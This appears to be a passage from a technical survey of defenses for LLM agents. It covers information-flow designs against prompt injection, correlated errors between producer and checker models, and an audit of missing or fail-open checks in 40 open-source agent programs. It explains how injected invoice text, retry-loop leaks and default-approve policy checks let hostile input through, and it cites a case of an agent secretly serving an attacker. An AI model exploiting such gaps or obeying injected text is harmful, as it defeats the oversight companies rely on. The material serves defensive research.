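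Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a case in which it is harmless for the sender to control the model's answer. An assistant has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. A separate model processes each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same by writing a real invoice. Each model processes only one file, so the hostile file cannot change the answer for any other.

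### When the plan branches

An agent can leak information through its choice of action as well as through the action's contents. If an agent e-mails a supplier only when the company's bank balance exceeds a threshold, the supplier learns something about the balance from receiving the e-mail. FIDES does not prevent such indirect flows. Costa and colleagues accept this because a strict ban would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

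CaMeL blocks a program from sending an e-mail inside a branch that depends on a secret. But *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows a gap in its tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns a new value to it. If a program skips an assignment when a secret balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, and a later test of that variable reveals that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades, and it affects any system that tracks only the steps a program actually takes.

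Garby and colleagues found a second leak outside the interpreter, in the ordinary loop that retries a plan after it fails. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and the loop allows many attempts. Twenty bits are enough to identify a balance among a million possible values.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label that each step of the program updates. A computer-checked proof in Lean shows that its programs satisfy noninterference. Roughly, if the secrets change, the probabilities of what an outsider can observe stay the same, except that the program may fail to finish. A developer can still decide to trust an untrusted value, but has to write that decision into the program, where a reviewer can find it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda was about as useful as CaMeL running without its rules,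 and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proof shows that labels spread correctly, but the company still has to write rules that forbid the right things.

Dongol considers noninterference too strict for a useful agent. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests reveals the user's free hours on purpose, so it can never satisfy noninterference. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and rules but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if prompt injection lets an attacker distinguish only those secrets that the attacker could also distinguish through some input to the reference agent. Under this definition, an injected request for the calendar causes no new leak, but an injected request for a password reset code does.

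Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. If the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right, an injection that reveals the whole secret at once still counts as relatively secure, because some guess could distinguish any two secrets even without the injection.

Dongol also proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the system takes away every tool that an injection could call before the model first reads untrusted text and never gives those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. If the system removes the tools only after the model has read untrusted text, the model can still use them in the meantime. An agent that processes one e-mail after another can recover its tools, but only in a new session that contains none of the earlier text.

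In the dual-LLM pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only corrupt an answer. The corrupted answer may depend on anything in the query, including secrets, so a quarantined model that reads Harlow Paper's invoice should not also receive other suppliers' bank details. Dongol's results concern leaks, so they do not cover an attack that makes the company pay the wrong party without revealing anything.

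### The cost in usefulness

Separation limits an agent most when its next step depends on what the untrusted text says. Costa and colleagues count 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks in this category. Some of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Its rules cannot distinguish a bill that the user wants the agent to follow from a hostile one.

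CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when its rules are switched on. Garby and colleagues report that the rules halve the share of banking tasks it completes. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on 21 Slack tasks, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 without the rules, depending on the model, and 4 to 6 with them.

Zhou and colleagues designed ELBA to protect agents with less loss in the tasks they can complete. An ELBA agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, whose types can specify which effects a program may have. A type checker rejects programs with forbidden effects before they run, and ELBA also checks labels during the run. Unlike a quarantined model, a sub-agent that has read untrusted text keeps its tools, but it may use them only in ways that the source of the text would be allowed to. ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with rules and 14 to 18 without. It also completed more than CaMeL when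 the researchers added attacks, finishing 40 to 52 of 105 runs compared with CaMeL's 22 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because its agents call the model again as new data comes in.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation. One agent reads everything but cannot act. It sends a hint about what to do next, at most 100 or 200 characters long, to a second agent that has the tools and sees no other untrusted text. The reading agent can see what the acting agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing. The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on software bugs with GPT-5.2.

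| Test | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defense | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software bugs | No defense | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software bugs | Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| Software bugs | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

Both comparisons somewhat favor Twin Agent. Hu and colleagues limited CaMeL to 3 attempts at a plan instead of the usual 10, which lowered its score from about 35%. Under strict separation, the acting agent received no information from the bug report, whereas Willison's pattern would have let it pass parts of the report along by name.

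A 100-character hint can carry hundreds of bits, so Twin Agent gives up the protection that small types provide. It relies instead on strong models being hard to persuade in so few words, and on a detector that screens each hint. Hu and colleagues tested it with attacks designed against it. These could make the reading agent copy a hostile hint every time, and the acting agent eventually followed the hint in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). No attack succeeded when they reran those 11 cases five times each, so the failures seem to depend on chance. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as a single agent and has no formal guarantee. It may suit a programming assistant whose changes someone reviews, but it is weak protection for payments made without approval.

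Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used *ORBIT*, a framework for testing defenses in groups of agents, to measure how a version of the dual-LLM pattern affected several agents fixing different bugs in the same software at the same time. It lowered the share of bugs they fixed by 9.2 percentage points, with or without an attack, and was the only one of four defenses that measurably hurt their work. In this version, the quarantined model passed on summaries of what the tools returned, and the summaries left out useful details.

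ORBIT's results provide little evidence about protection against prompt injection, because Hagag and colleagues tested the defenses against other threats. When one agent in the group worked for the attacker, separation lowered the attacker's success rate from 72% to 48%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A model that monitored each action lowered it to 12%. Separation assumes that the agent with the tools is honest, so it is the wrong defense when that agent works for the attacker.

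### An honest mistake passes through

Separation protects against hostile instructions, but it does not correct the quarantined model's mistakes. If the model swaps two digits and returns 1840.00 instead of 1480.00, the wrong amount gets the same untrusted label as the right one would, so a rule that allows the right payment also allows the wrong one. The 5,000-euro limit in the rules above blocks the hostile amount of 14800.00, but it would not block a false amount under the limit. A rule that accepted only trusted amounts would block all of these wrong amounts, but it would also block every other amount that came from an invoice.

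Labels can prevent accidental errors when a trusted source holds the value. Zhou and colleagues had agents compile lists of computer science papers. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 entries. In ELBA, the agent could write only entries that came directly from a publication database, and none of its 925 entries had such an error, though the agent could still choose an irrelevant paper. The supplier's bank account is protected from copying errors in the same way, because it comes from the registry and no model has to copy it. The amount of a new invoice usually has no such source, so a gate still has to compare it with the document.

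## When the checker fails together with what it checks

A gate that compares each record with its invoice will miss some wrong amounts and reject some right ones. The rates of these two errors determine how much one gate helps. How much a second gate adds also depends on whether it misses the same wrong amounts as the first.

### One gate, then two

Suppose 10% of the invoice model's records are wrong. A gate catches 80% of the wrong records but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 records:

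| | Released | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Good | 855 | 45 |
| Total | 875 | 125 |

The gate cuts the share of wrong records from 10% to 2.3% (20 / 875). Of the records it rejects, 36% were good (45 / 125). In general, if w is the share of wrong records, c the catch rate and f the rate of false rejections,

wrong share after the gate = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

Now the company adds a second gate of the same quality and pays only if both gates pass the record. If the gates err independently, the second one catches 80% of the remaining 20 wrong records and rejects 5% of the 855 good ones. That leaves 4 wrong records and about 812 good ones, so the share of wrong records falls to about 0.5%. If both gates always give the same verdict, the second one rejects no further records and the share stays at 2.3%.

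Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let m be the probability that each gate misses a wrong record, and φ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

P(both miss) = m² + φ × m(1 − m)

If each gate misses 20% of the wrong records (m = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is φ = 0.4, then 10.4% of the wrong records pass both gates, compared with 4% if the misses were independent. If the same correlation applies to false rejections, about 1.2% of the released records are wrong.

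A second gate can slightly raise the share of released records that are wrong. If it misses the same 20 wrong records as the first gate but rejects 45 good ones that the first gate passed, 20 of the 830 released records are wrong, or 2.4%.

### Testing a gate on the producer's own mistakes

The 80% in this example is the gate's catch rate for this particular model's errors. If a company measures the rate on those errors, the result already accounts for any weakness the gate shares with the model, but a rate taken from elsewhere may not account for it.

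Suppose a tester types random wrong amounts into good records, and the gate catches 80% of them. The model's real errors come mostly from blurred scans, which the gate also misreads, so it catches only 30% of the real errors. If the model produces 100 wrong records, the gate releases 70 of them along with 855 good ones. The wrong share of released records is then 7.6%, instead of the 2.3% expected from the test.

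To test two gates, the company can collect 100 records the model is known to have got wrong and count how many pass both. About 4 would pass if the gates fail independently and 20 if they always give the same verdict, so even this small sample would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases. The company needs to repeat the test whenever it replaces the model.

### Which way the independence assumption errs

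For two components with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + C

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + C

C is the covariance, which is positive when the components tend to succeed and fail on the same runs. Anyone who just multiplies the rates assumes that C is zero.

Suppose each of two components succeeds on 90% of runs. If they fail independently, both succeed on 81% of runs and both fail on 1%. If they always fail on the same runs, both succeed on 90% and both fail on 10%.

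Multiplying success rates is too pessimistic for a chain of two components that each work 90% of the time and always fail together. It predicts that the chain works 81% of the time, when it actually works 90% of the time. If one of the components instead checks the other's output, an error gets through when both fail. Multiplying their failure rates predicts that this happens 1% of the time, which is too optimistic by a factor of ten, because both fail 10% of the time.

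The covariance can also be negative. Suppose a model's most common error is swapping digits, and the gate searches the invoice for the exact amount the model returned. The gate is then especially good at catching the errors the model tends to make, so assuming independence would understate the gate's value.

### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose four conditions for joining components appeared earlier, also tested how far agents fail together. In August 2026 they published an experiment with 18,000 "missions" (short retail and finance tasks involving, for example, order arithmetic, refund rules and transaction limits). They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting results. Two agents worked on each mission in turn, and ordinary code decided whether each agent had met its own contract.

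The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or a Google model, with 6,000 missions for each of the three options.

| Second agent's model | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
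| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

With two copies of the same model, the first agent failed on 39.4% of missions. If the two agents' failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

The fourth column misleadingly favors staying with the same company because Ministral is a weaker model. It failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma, and those extra failures lower its percentage without making its other failures any less tied to the first agent's. The odds ratio avoids this problem by dividing the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded.

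Measured by the odds ratio, using a different model reduced the dependence a lot, although it remained strong. The difference between the two companies was small enough to be due to chance. In two other arrangements of agents, changing the model again reduced the dependence. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that changing the company would reduce it further, but this had no consistent effect. They chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had registered beforehand also showed less dependence with a different model.

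The second agent in this experiment was another worker, not a reviewer. It received the first agent's output and had to meet its own contract. Its score did not depend on finding the first agent's mistakes, so the 90.0% is not the rate at which a reviewer misses errors. Part of that figure may come from the handoff, because a bad output from the first agent spoils the second agent's input.

In one of the other arrangements, several agents worked on the same mission with no handoff. None saw another's output, and a program combined their results. Two copies of Mistral Small still failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed. This is good evidence about a gate that redoes the producer's work, such as a second copy of the invoice model rereading the invoice, but weaker evidence about a reviewer that looks for faults in a finished record, which is a different task.

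The experiment is also a limited guide to choosing models. The agents were mid-sized models that failed more than a third of the missions, and the researchers tried only one substitute from each company. The substitutes differed in both ability and training, so the results can't show which mattered.

### Bounds that do not need independence

A company may know how often each component succeeds but not how their failures overlap. The Fréchet bound covers every possible overlap. For m components, the probability that all succeed is at least

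max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

and at most the lowest of the individual rates.

If four components each succeed on 75% of runs, their rates add up to 3, and subtracting 3 (one less than the number of components) gives a minimum end-to-end success rate of zero. This happens if each component fails on a different quarter of the runs. If the failures were independent, about 32% of runs would succeed, and if all four components failed on the same runs, 75% would.

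The bound is far more useful when components are reliable. If four components each succeed 99% of the time, the bound guarantees that all four succeed together at least 96% of the time, almost the same as the 96.1% from multiplying their success rates.

If two gates each miss 20% of wrong records, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Without evidence on how their misses overlap, a company can't claim that the second gate makes payments any safer.

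Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often components succeed together. Take three components that each succeed on 60% of runs, where each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The first component succeeds on 60% of runs. Within those runs, the second also succeeds on 46.5% of all runs, and so does the third. These two portions must overlap by at least

46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all runs

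All three therefore succeed at least 33% of the time, whereas the Fréchet floor from the individual rates is zero.

For larger groups, a linear program, a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value of a sum under given constraints, can be used. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program finds a probability for each pattern so that together they fit the measurements and make success by all four as unlikely as possible. The result is the minimum probability that all four succeed, under any kind of dependence consistent with the measurements.

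Four copies of Mistral Small were tested on 717 missions. Their individual and pairwise success rates implied, after allowing for sampling error, that all four would succeed together on at least 24.55% of missions. Adding the rates at which each group of three succeeded together raised this lower bound to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of the missions.

Anyone who has run all four components on the same tasks can measure that 53.3% directly, and an ordinary confidence limit would then give a floor of about 50%. The linear program is more useful when a company has tested parts of a chain together but not the whole chain. It becomes impractical for long chains because each new component doubles the number of patterns.

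Bhardwaj and colleagues show by simulation that another option, fitting a statistical model of the dependence, can fail. They chose a true distribution with the same individual and pairwise rates as the fitted model but a lower chance that all three components would succeed (33.0% instead of 39.2%). The fitted model's floor on that chance should have been valid in 95% of trials, but it was valid in 36% of trials with 250 runs each and 1% of trials with 2,000. More data made the floor less reliable because the estimate tightened around the wrong value. The linear program's floor was valid in every trial.

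They also address teams that stop testing when the results look good, which makes ordinary confidence limits unreliable. Their alternative is a running score that starts at 1. To certify a success rate above 80%, for example, each success can multiply the score by 1.125 and each failure can halve it. The team may issue the certificate when the score reaches 20, which takes at least 26 successes. If the next run's chance of success, given all earlier results, never exceeds 80%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This doesn't require the components or the runs to be independent.

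All of these guarantees apply only to the kind of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement that the team tested.

### Different models, same wrong answer

Studies of other models also find that errors overlap, even between companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points in this set, and by about 7 in a second set of 349 models. This fits the finding by Bhardwaj and colleagues that company has a weak effect.

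Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark several good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. Such mistakes could also help explain why more accurate models agree more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

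An invoice amount can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. Suppose a gate has two models read the same invoice and releases the record only if their amounts match. A wrong amount gets through only if both models return it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that suits this gate. Among pairs of answers where at least one is wrong, it measures the share where both models give the same wrong answer.

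Many errors in reading invoices are not random, so two models may make the same one. Both may mistake the subtotal for the total, or follow the same instruction hidden in the invoice. Random misreadings of an amount, by contrast, would rarely coincide.

Larger panels of models add less than their numbers suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel's n votes:

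effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.391, close to the 0.4 in the example with two gates. Nine models are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes, and with the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas Kohli calculated that independent models would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%.

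The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes, and 4.8 and 4.0 on two other sets of questions. The comparison may favor people, because the answer key was a human vote and Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

Other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models acting as judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. That panel still did better than any single member, so combining votes can help even when they are correlated.

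*SynthAVE* also found a larger effect of model family, with errors correlating at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. This need not conflict with the weak effect of company in the other two studies. The 21 judges apparently included the same model with different prompts, so part of the gap may come from comparing a model with itself.

### Models that review other models' work

Shared errors matter most when one model judges another's answer. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

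In Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, models read complete solutions and judged whether they were right. The study covered 37 open models and nine kinds of problem, and measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gain for the single invoice gate at the start is 97.7 − 90 = 7.7 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from another model family. A checker was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what the checker would have written. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but no better at improving on their own.

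Checking also helped more with mathematics and Sudoku than with factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. By analogy, a second model should be more useful for checking whether line items add up than for recalling whether a supplier usually charges for delivery.

A second model helped in an experiment reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%.

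The benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. The errors were also planted, so the test is weak evidence of whether a reviewer overlooks the mistakes that a model makes by itself.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested newer models as reviewers on such mistakes. Ten models wrote code without supervision, and each then reviewed 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations of the same requests. Seven, including four Claude models and Kimi K3, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

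Every reviewer's catch rate exceeded its false rejection rate by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 75 points for the invoice gate. A reviewer that rejects 45% of good work could therefore catch at most 60% of bad work. If it catches that 60% and 10% of all the work is wrong, then 7.5% of what it releases is still wrong, and 87% of what it rejects was good. The result depends on what the reviewers could see, and more information about the intended behavior might have helped them.

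Misleading information can also cause different review models to make the same mistake. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested code-review agents, which opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but found the bug in only 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both described what the code was supposed to do. The models' different training did not prevent the error, because they all relied on the same false description. The agents could have tested the claim by running the code, but they rarely did.

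*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a separate specification can only compare code with itself, just as a model given only the invoice record cannot detect that 1840.00 is wrong.

### What each kind of checker shares with the producer

How much a checker's errors overlap with the producer's depends on what the two share, which may be training, a source, a specification or the output of an earlier component.

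| Checker | What it shares with the invoice model | An error both may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code that adds up the line items | The figures the model extracted, and the developer's assumptions | A discount that the model left out of both the items and the total |
| Search for the amount in the invoice | The text of the invoice, including errors from scanning | A hidden line with a false amount |
| Comparison with the purchase order | Little, if code finds the order without the model | A wrong price in the order itself |
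| Another copy of the model | Training, and the text of the invoice | Most of the model's own misreadings |
| A different model | Similar training data, and the text of the invoice | An ambiguous total that both read the same way |
| A person with the original invoice | The invoice, and the record if the person sees it first | A convincing forgery |

Ordinary code shares no training with the model, and text in an invoice cannot persuade it to ignore a rule. But programs can still share a weakness, as the three gates in the finance pipeline did when they relied on the same kind of reference. A second program helps most if it uses different data from the first.

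A lookup is an independent check on the model only if its source is independent of what the model read. The text search fails if the scanning software has already misread the invoice, because the model and the search work from the same text. A lookup also gives no protection if the model chooses which source to search. If the model reads the supplier as Harlow Papers and looks up that name, the registry can confirm the wrong company.

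Using a different model as the checker usually adds some independence, more than using a copy of the same model. Either can still be worth having for judgments that code cannot make, such as whether a passage states what the company owes now. The company should measure how many real errors the checker catches before relying on it.

People bring a different background than models do, and some evidence suggests that their errors overlap less. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. These figures compare people with other people and models with other models, so they do not show how often a person misses a model's errors.

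A human reviewer who sees the recorded amount of 1840.00 first may just glance at the invoice and approve that amount. If the reviewer instead types in the amount from the invoice before seeing the record, the company gets a second reading that a program can compare with the record. This takes longer, so the company might reserve it for large payments and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose the scanning software misreads 1,480.00 on an invoice as 1,840.00. The invoice model, a second model and a text search may all confirm the wrong amount, because all three work from the scanned text. The purchase order and the original invoice would still show 1,480.00.

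## What agent programs enforce in practice

A gate protects the payment program only if a developer has written the right one. Weng and colleagues surveyed 40 open-source agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex, to measure how often developers do this. The programs include coding agents, research assistants and trading systems, and together contain 13.4 million lines of code. The survey examined 496 call sites, the places in the code where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

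### Deriving a contract without reading the code

Reading a program shows which checks it has, but a missing check leaves no trace in the code. An analyst who starts from the code also tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents, each with its own separate context:

1. A specification agent reads the call site and describes its job, its inputs and how the program uses the result. It leaves out the existing prompts, parsers and checks.
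2. A derivation agent reads only this description and lists the constraints the job requires. This is the expected contract.
3. An extraction agent reads only the code and lists the constraints the program applies. This is the implemented contract.
4. A comparison agent decides how well the implemented contract satisfies each expected constraint.

The invoice reader's description might state that the model reads a supplier invoice and that a program pays the resulting amount without human approval. The derivation agent could conclude from this description alone that the amount must match the invoice, whether or not the code checks this.

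The derivation agent could include a constraint only if it could describe a failure that the constraint would prevent. The constraint also had to accept every legitimate result and could not already be implied by the other constraints.

Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments. They checked every item in most steps and a sample of items in the two largest. When they reviewed the expected contracts, they could not see the code either.

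The expected contract is still a reconstruction, and other analysts might include different constraints. The specification agent has to read the code, so implementation details could end up in its description. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The agents could also all miss the same constraints, which is harder to rule out because all four ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If they all miss a constraint and the reviewers don't add it, the study cannot detect that programs lack it.

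### Where the outputs go

One reply can contain several results, so the 496 call sites produce 917 outputs. Of these, 48% either determine which code runs next (control flow) or are run as code themselves (execution). In 73% of these cases, no person sees the output, because only the program or other models use it.

Free text makes up 40% of the outputs that reach control flow or execution. For example, the coding agent Aider adds a file to its conversation whenever a reply names it. Programs run 66 of the free-text outputs as code.

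Some model outputs influence a decision only after passing through other models. In STORM, a program that researches a topic and writes an article about it, such chains have up to 12 steps. Counting these indirect routes raises the share of outputs that reach a decision from 48% to 54%. A hidden instruction on a web page could therefore affect a decision several model calls later.

The 48% leaves out some very important outputs. An invoice amount that the payment program always pays would count as ordinary data, because it does not change which code runs. The share also varies between programs, from 0% to 100% among the coding agents alone.

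### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how strongly a program enforces them. The table applies each level to the clause of the invoice contract that requires the company to pay only suppliers in its registry.

| Level | How the clause could work | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model to return only registered suppliers | A model error or an injected instruction |
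| Code-checked | A program looks up the supplier and rejects the record if the name is missing | A bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | The payment program can send money only to accounts in the registry | Nothing the model does, since it has no way to pay anyone else |

Even the strongest level depends on a correct registry. If a fraudster has already added an account to it, the program can pay that account.

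Of the 5,017 constraints in the 40 programs, 70.5% were code-checked, 7.6% were capability-bound, and 22% were prompt-only. Among constraints that shape the request to the model, 67% were prompt-only. Code cannot check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 concerned form, which code can always check. In TradingAgents, a program for financial analysis, one prompt specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, while the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

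Most code that handles the reply is meant to keep the program running. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry. Only 114 compared a value with a permitted list or range. Capability-bound constraints give the strongest protection, but they made up only 6.7% of constraints on the most consequential calls, where an output could reach control flow or execution, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

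### Many checks, few complete contracts

At 82% of call sites, code checks something both before and after the call. Yet the programs did not fully satisfy 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. The table shows how the comparison agent classified them, with possible examples for the clause requiring the amount to match the invoice.

| Verdict | Share | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 37% | Code compares every amount with the invoice before payment |
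| Partial | 39% | Code compares amounts in euros but not in dollars |
| Missing | 15% | Nothing compares the amount with the invoice |
| Conflicting | 5% | The program pays even when the amounts differ |
| Misplaced | 4% | The comparison takes place after the payment |

Only 26 of 492 call sites (5.3%) satisfied their whole expected contract, and the median call site satisfied a third of it. The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because one weak constraint is enough to fail a call site. If a call site has four constraints and each has an independent 37% chance of being satisfied, the chance that all four are is

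0.37⁴ = 1.9%

Even if programs satisfied 90% of constraints, only about 66% of such call sites would be complete, so the 63% figure is a better measure of how much is missing.

The gap was largest after the call, where programs failed to satisfy 72% of the expected postconditions. Programs also relied most on code at this stage, using it to check 97% of the constraints they implemented. The code often tested whether a reply parsed, but not whether its content was acceptable. Programs also often used weaker protection than required. Of the expected constraints that called for a capability limit, only 25% had one, while 40% had a code check instead.

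### Ten kinds of gap

Weng and colleagues found 1,697 gaps between the expected and implemented contracts, and ten patterns account for all but 12 of them. The last column shows how each pattern could occur in the invoice system.

| Pattern | Gaps | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | 330 | The program sends the model an empty scan |
| Over-broad authority | 90 | The model that reads invoices can also change suppliers' bank details |
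| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The prompt doesn't say whether "amount" means the total or the unpaid balance |
| Faulty request assembly | 93 | The program pastes the invoice into the prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
| Partial format check | 249 | Code checks that an amount is present, but not that it is a number |
| Unchecked content | 253 | Code accepts 1840.00 without comparing it with the invoice |
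| Fail-open handling | 146 | When the currency is unreadable, the program assumes euros |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The model chooses "refund", which was not among its options, and the program issues one |
| Prompt-only check | 43 | The prompt asks the model to flag duplicates, but no code looks for them |
| Path-dependent check | 101 | The program checks e-mailed invoices but not uploaded ones |

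Each pattern appeared in at least 12 of the 40 programs. For example, SWE-agent, which repairs software, has a path-dependent check. It limits the model to one action per reply, but only when the reply is formatted as a function call.

### Two checks that approve by default

STORM prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate. The model should reply "Yes." if it is, or "No." with the number of the rule the topic breaks. The code rejects the topic if the reply starts with "No" and approves it otherwise.

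This works as long as the model follows the format. If it writes "no" in lower case, declines to answer, or replies "This topic breaks rule 2", STORM approves the topic. If the reply starts "Nothing wrong with this topic", STORM rejects it. The code also rejects the topic if it raises an exception, but an unexpected reply doesn't raise one. Approving only the exact reply "Yes." would make the check fail closed.

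Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a more elaborate, optional policy check with the same weakness. Before a tool runs, the program can prompt a model to judge whether the proposed call complies with a security policy. The model should return a decision to allow the call, deny it, or ask the user.

The code has six ways to return a result. Five allow the call, and the sixth can block it only if the model's reply parses. The code allows the call if the reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request to the model fails. If a tool has no policy, the code has the model check the call against an empty one.

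Gemini CLI has two further guards that would block the call if the policy check reported an error. They never do, because the policy check returns an ordinary approval whenever it encounters an error. Adding more guards after this check would help only if they examined the tool call themselves. The policy check is off by default, so the fault affects only users who turned it on for extra protection.

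### From missing checks to harmful actions

Many of the missing constraints would never cause a security problem. To find those that could, Weng and colleagues traced by hand whether a bad value could reach code that would act on it.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaps between expected and implemented contracts | 1,697 |
| Gaps with a complete path from a bad value to a harmful effect | 290 |
| Gaps where the missing constraint would break or narrow that path | 114 |
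| Separate mechanisms behind these gaps | 60 |
| Mechanisms that the researchers triggered | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms where a code fix stopped the original case | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms that a fix closed completely | 23 |

The researchers found no harmful path for 83% of the gaps. A later check blocked some of these, and many arose before the model had replied. But the screening also excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a worse result. That group might include a misread invoice amount, which costs the company money. The 17% with a harmful path is therefore an estimate of security risk, not of all costly errors.

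A missing constraint lay on a harmful path in 23 of the 138 gaps with unvalidated actions and 23 of the 101 with path-dependent checks, but in only 1 of the 146 with fail-open handling. A developer with limited time could therefore start by checking that the model's chosen action is one the program offered, and that every route to an action has the same checks.

Enforcement can fail without an attacker. In all five test runs, JARVIS, which uses a model to choose tools for a task, accepted a tool that was not among the candidates. In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, a policy component refused a click, but the code that performed clicks never read that decision.

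Triggering the fault required a model to produce the bad value in 58 of the 60 mechanisms; the other two needed no model. Weng and colleagues tested those 58 with one model, deepseek-v4-flash, trying up to ten wordings for each, and triggered 36. The tests show that a fault can occur, but not how often it would occur with the models these programs normally use. In 15 of the 22 that did not trigger, the model or its provider's safety layer declined to produce the value, a protection that a company could lose by switching models.

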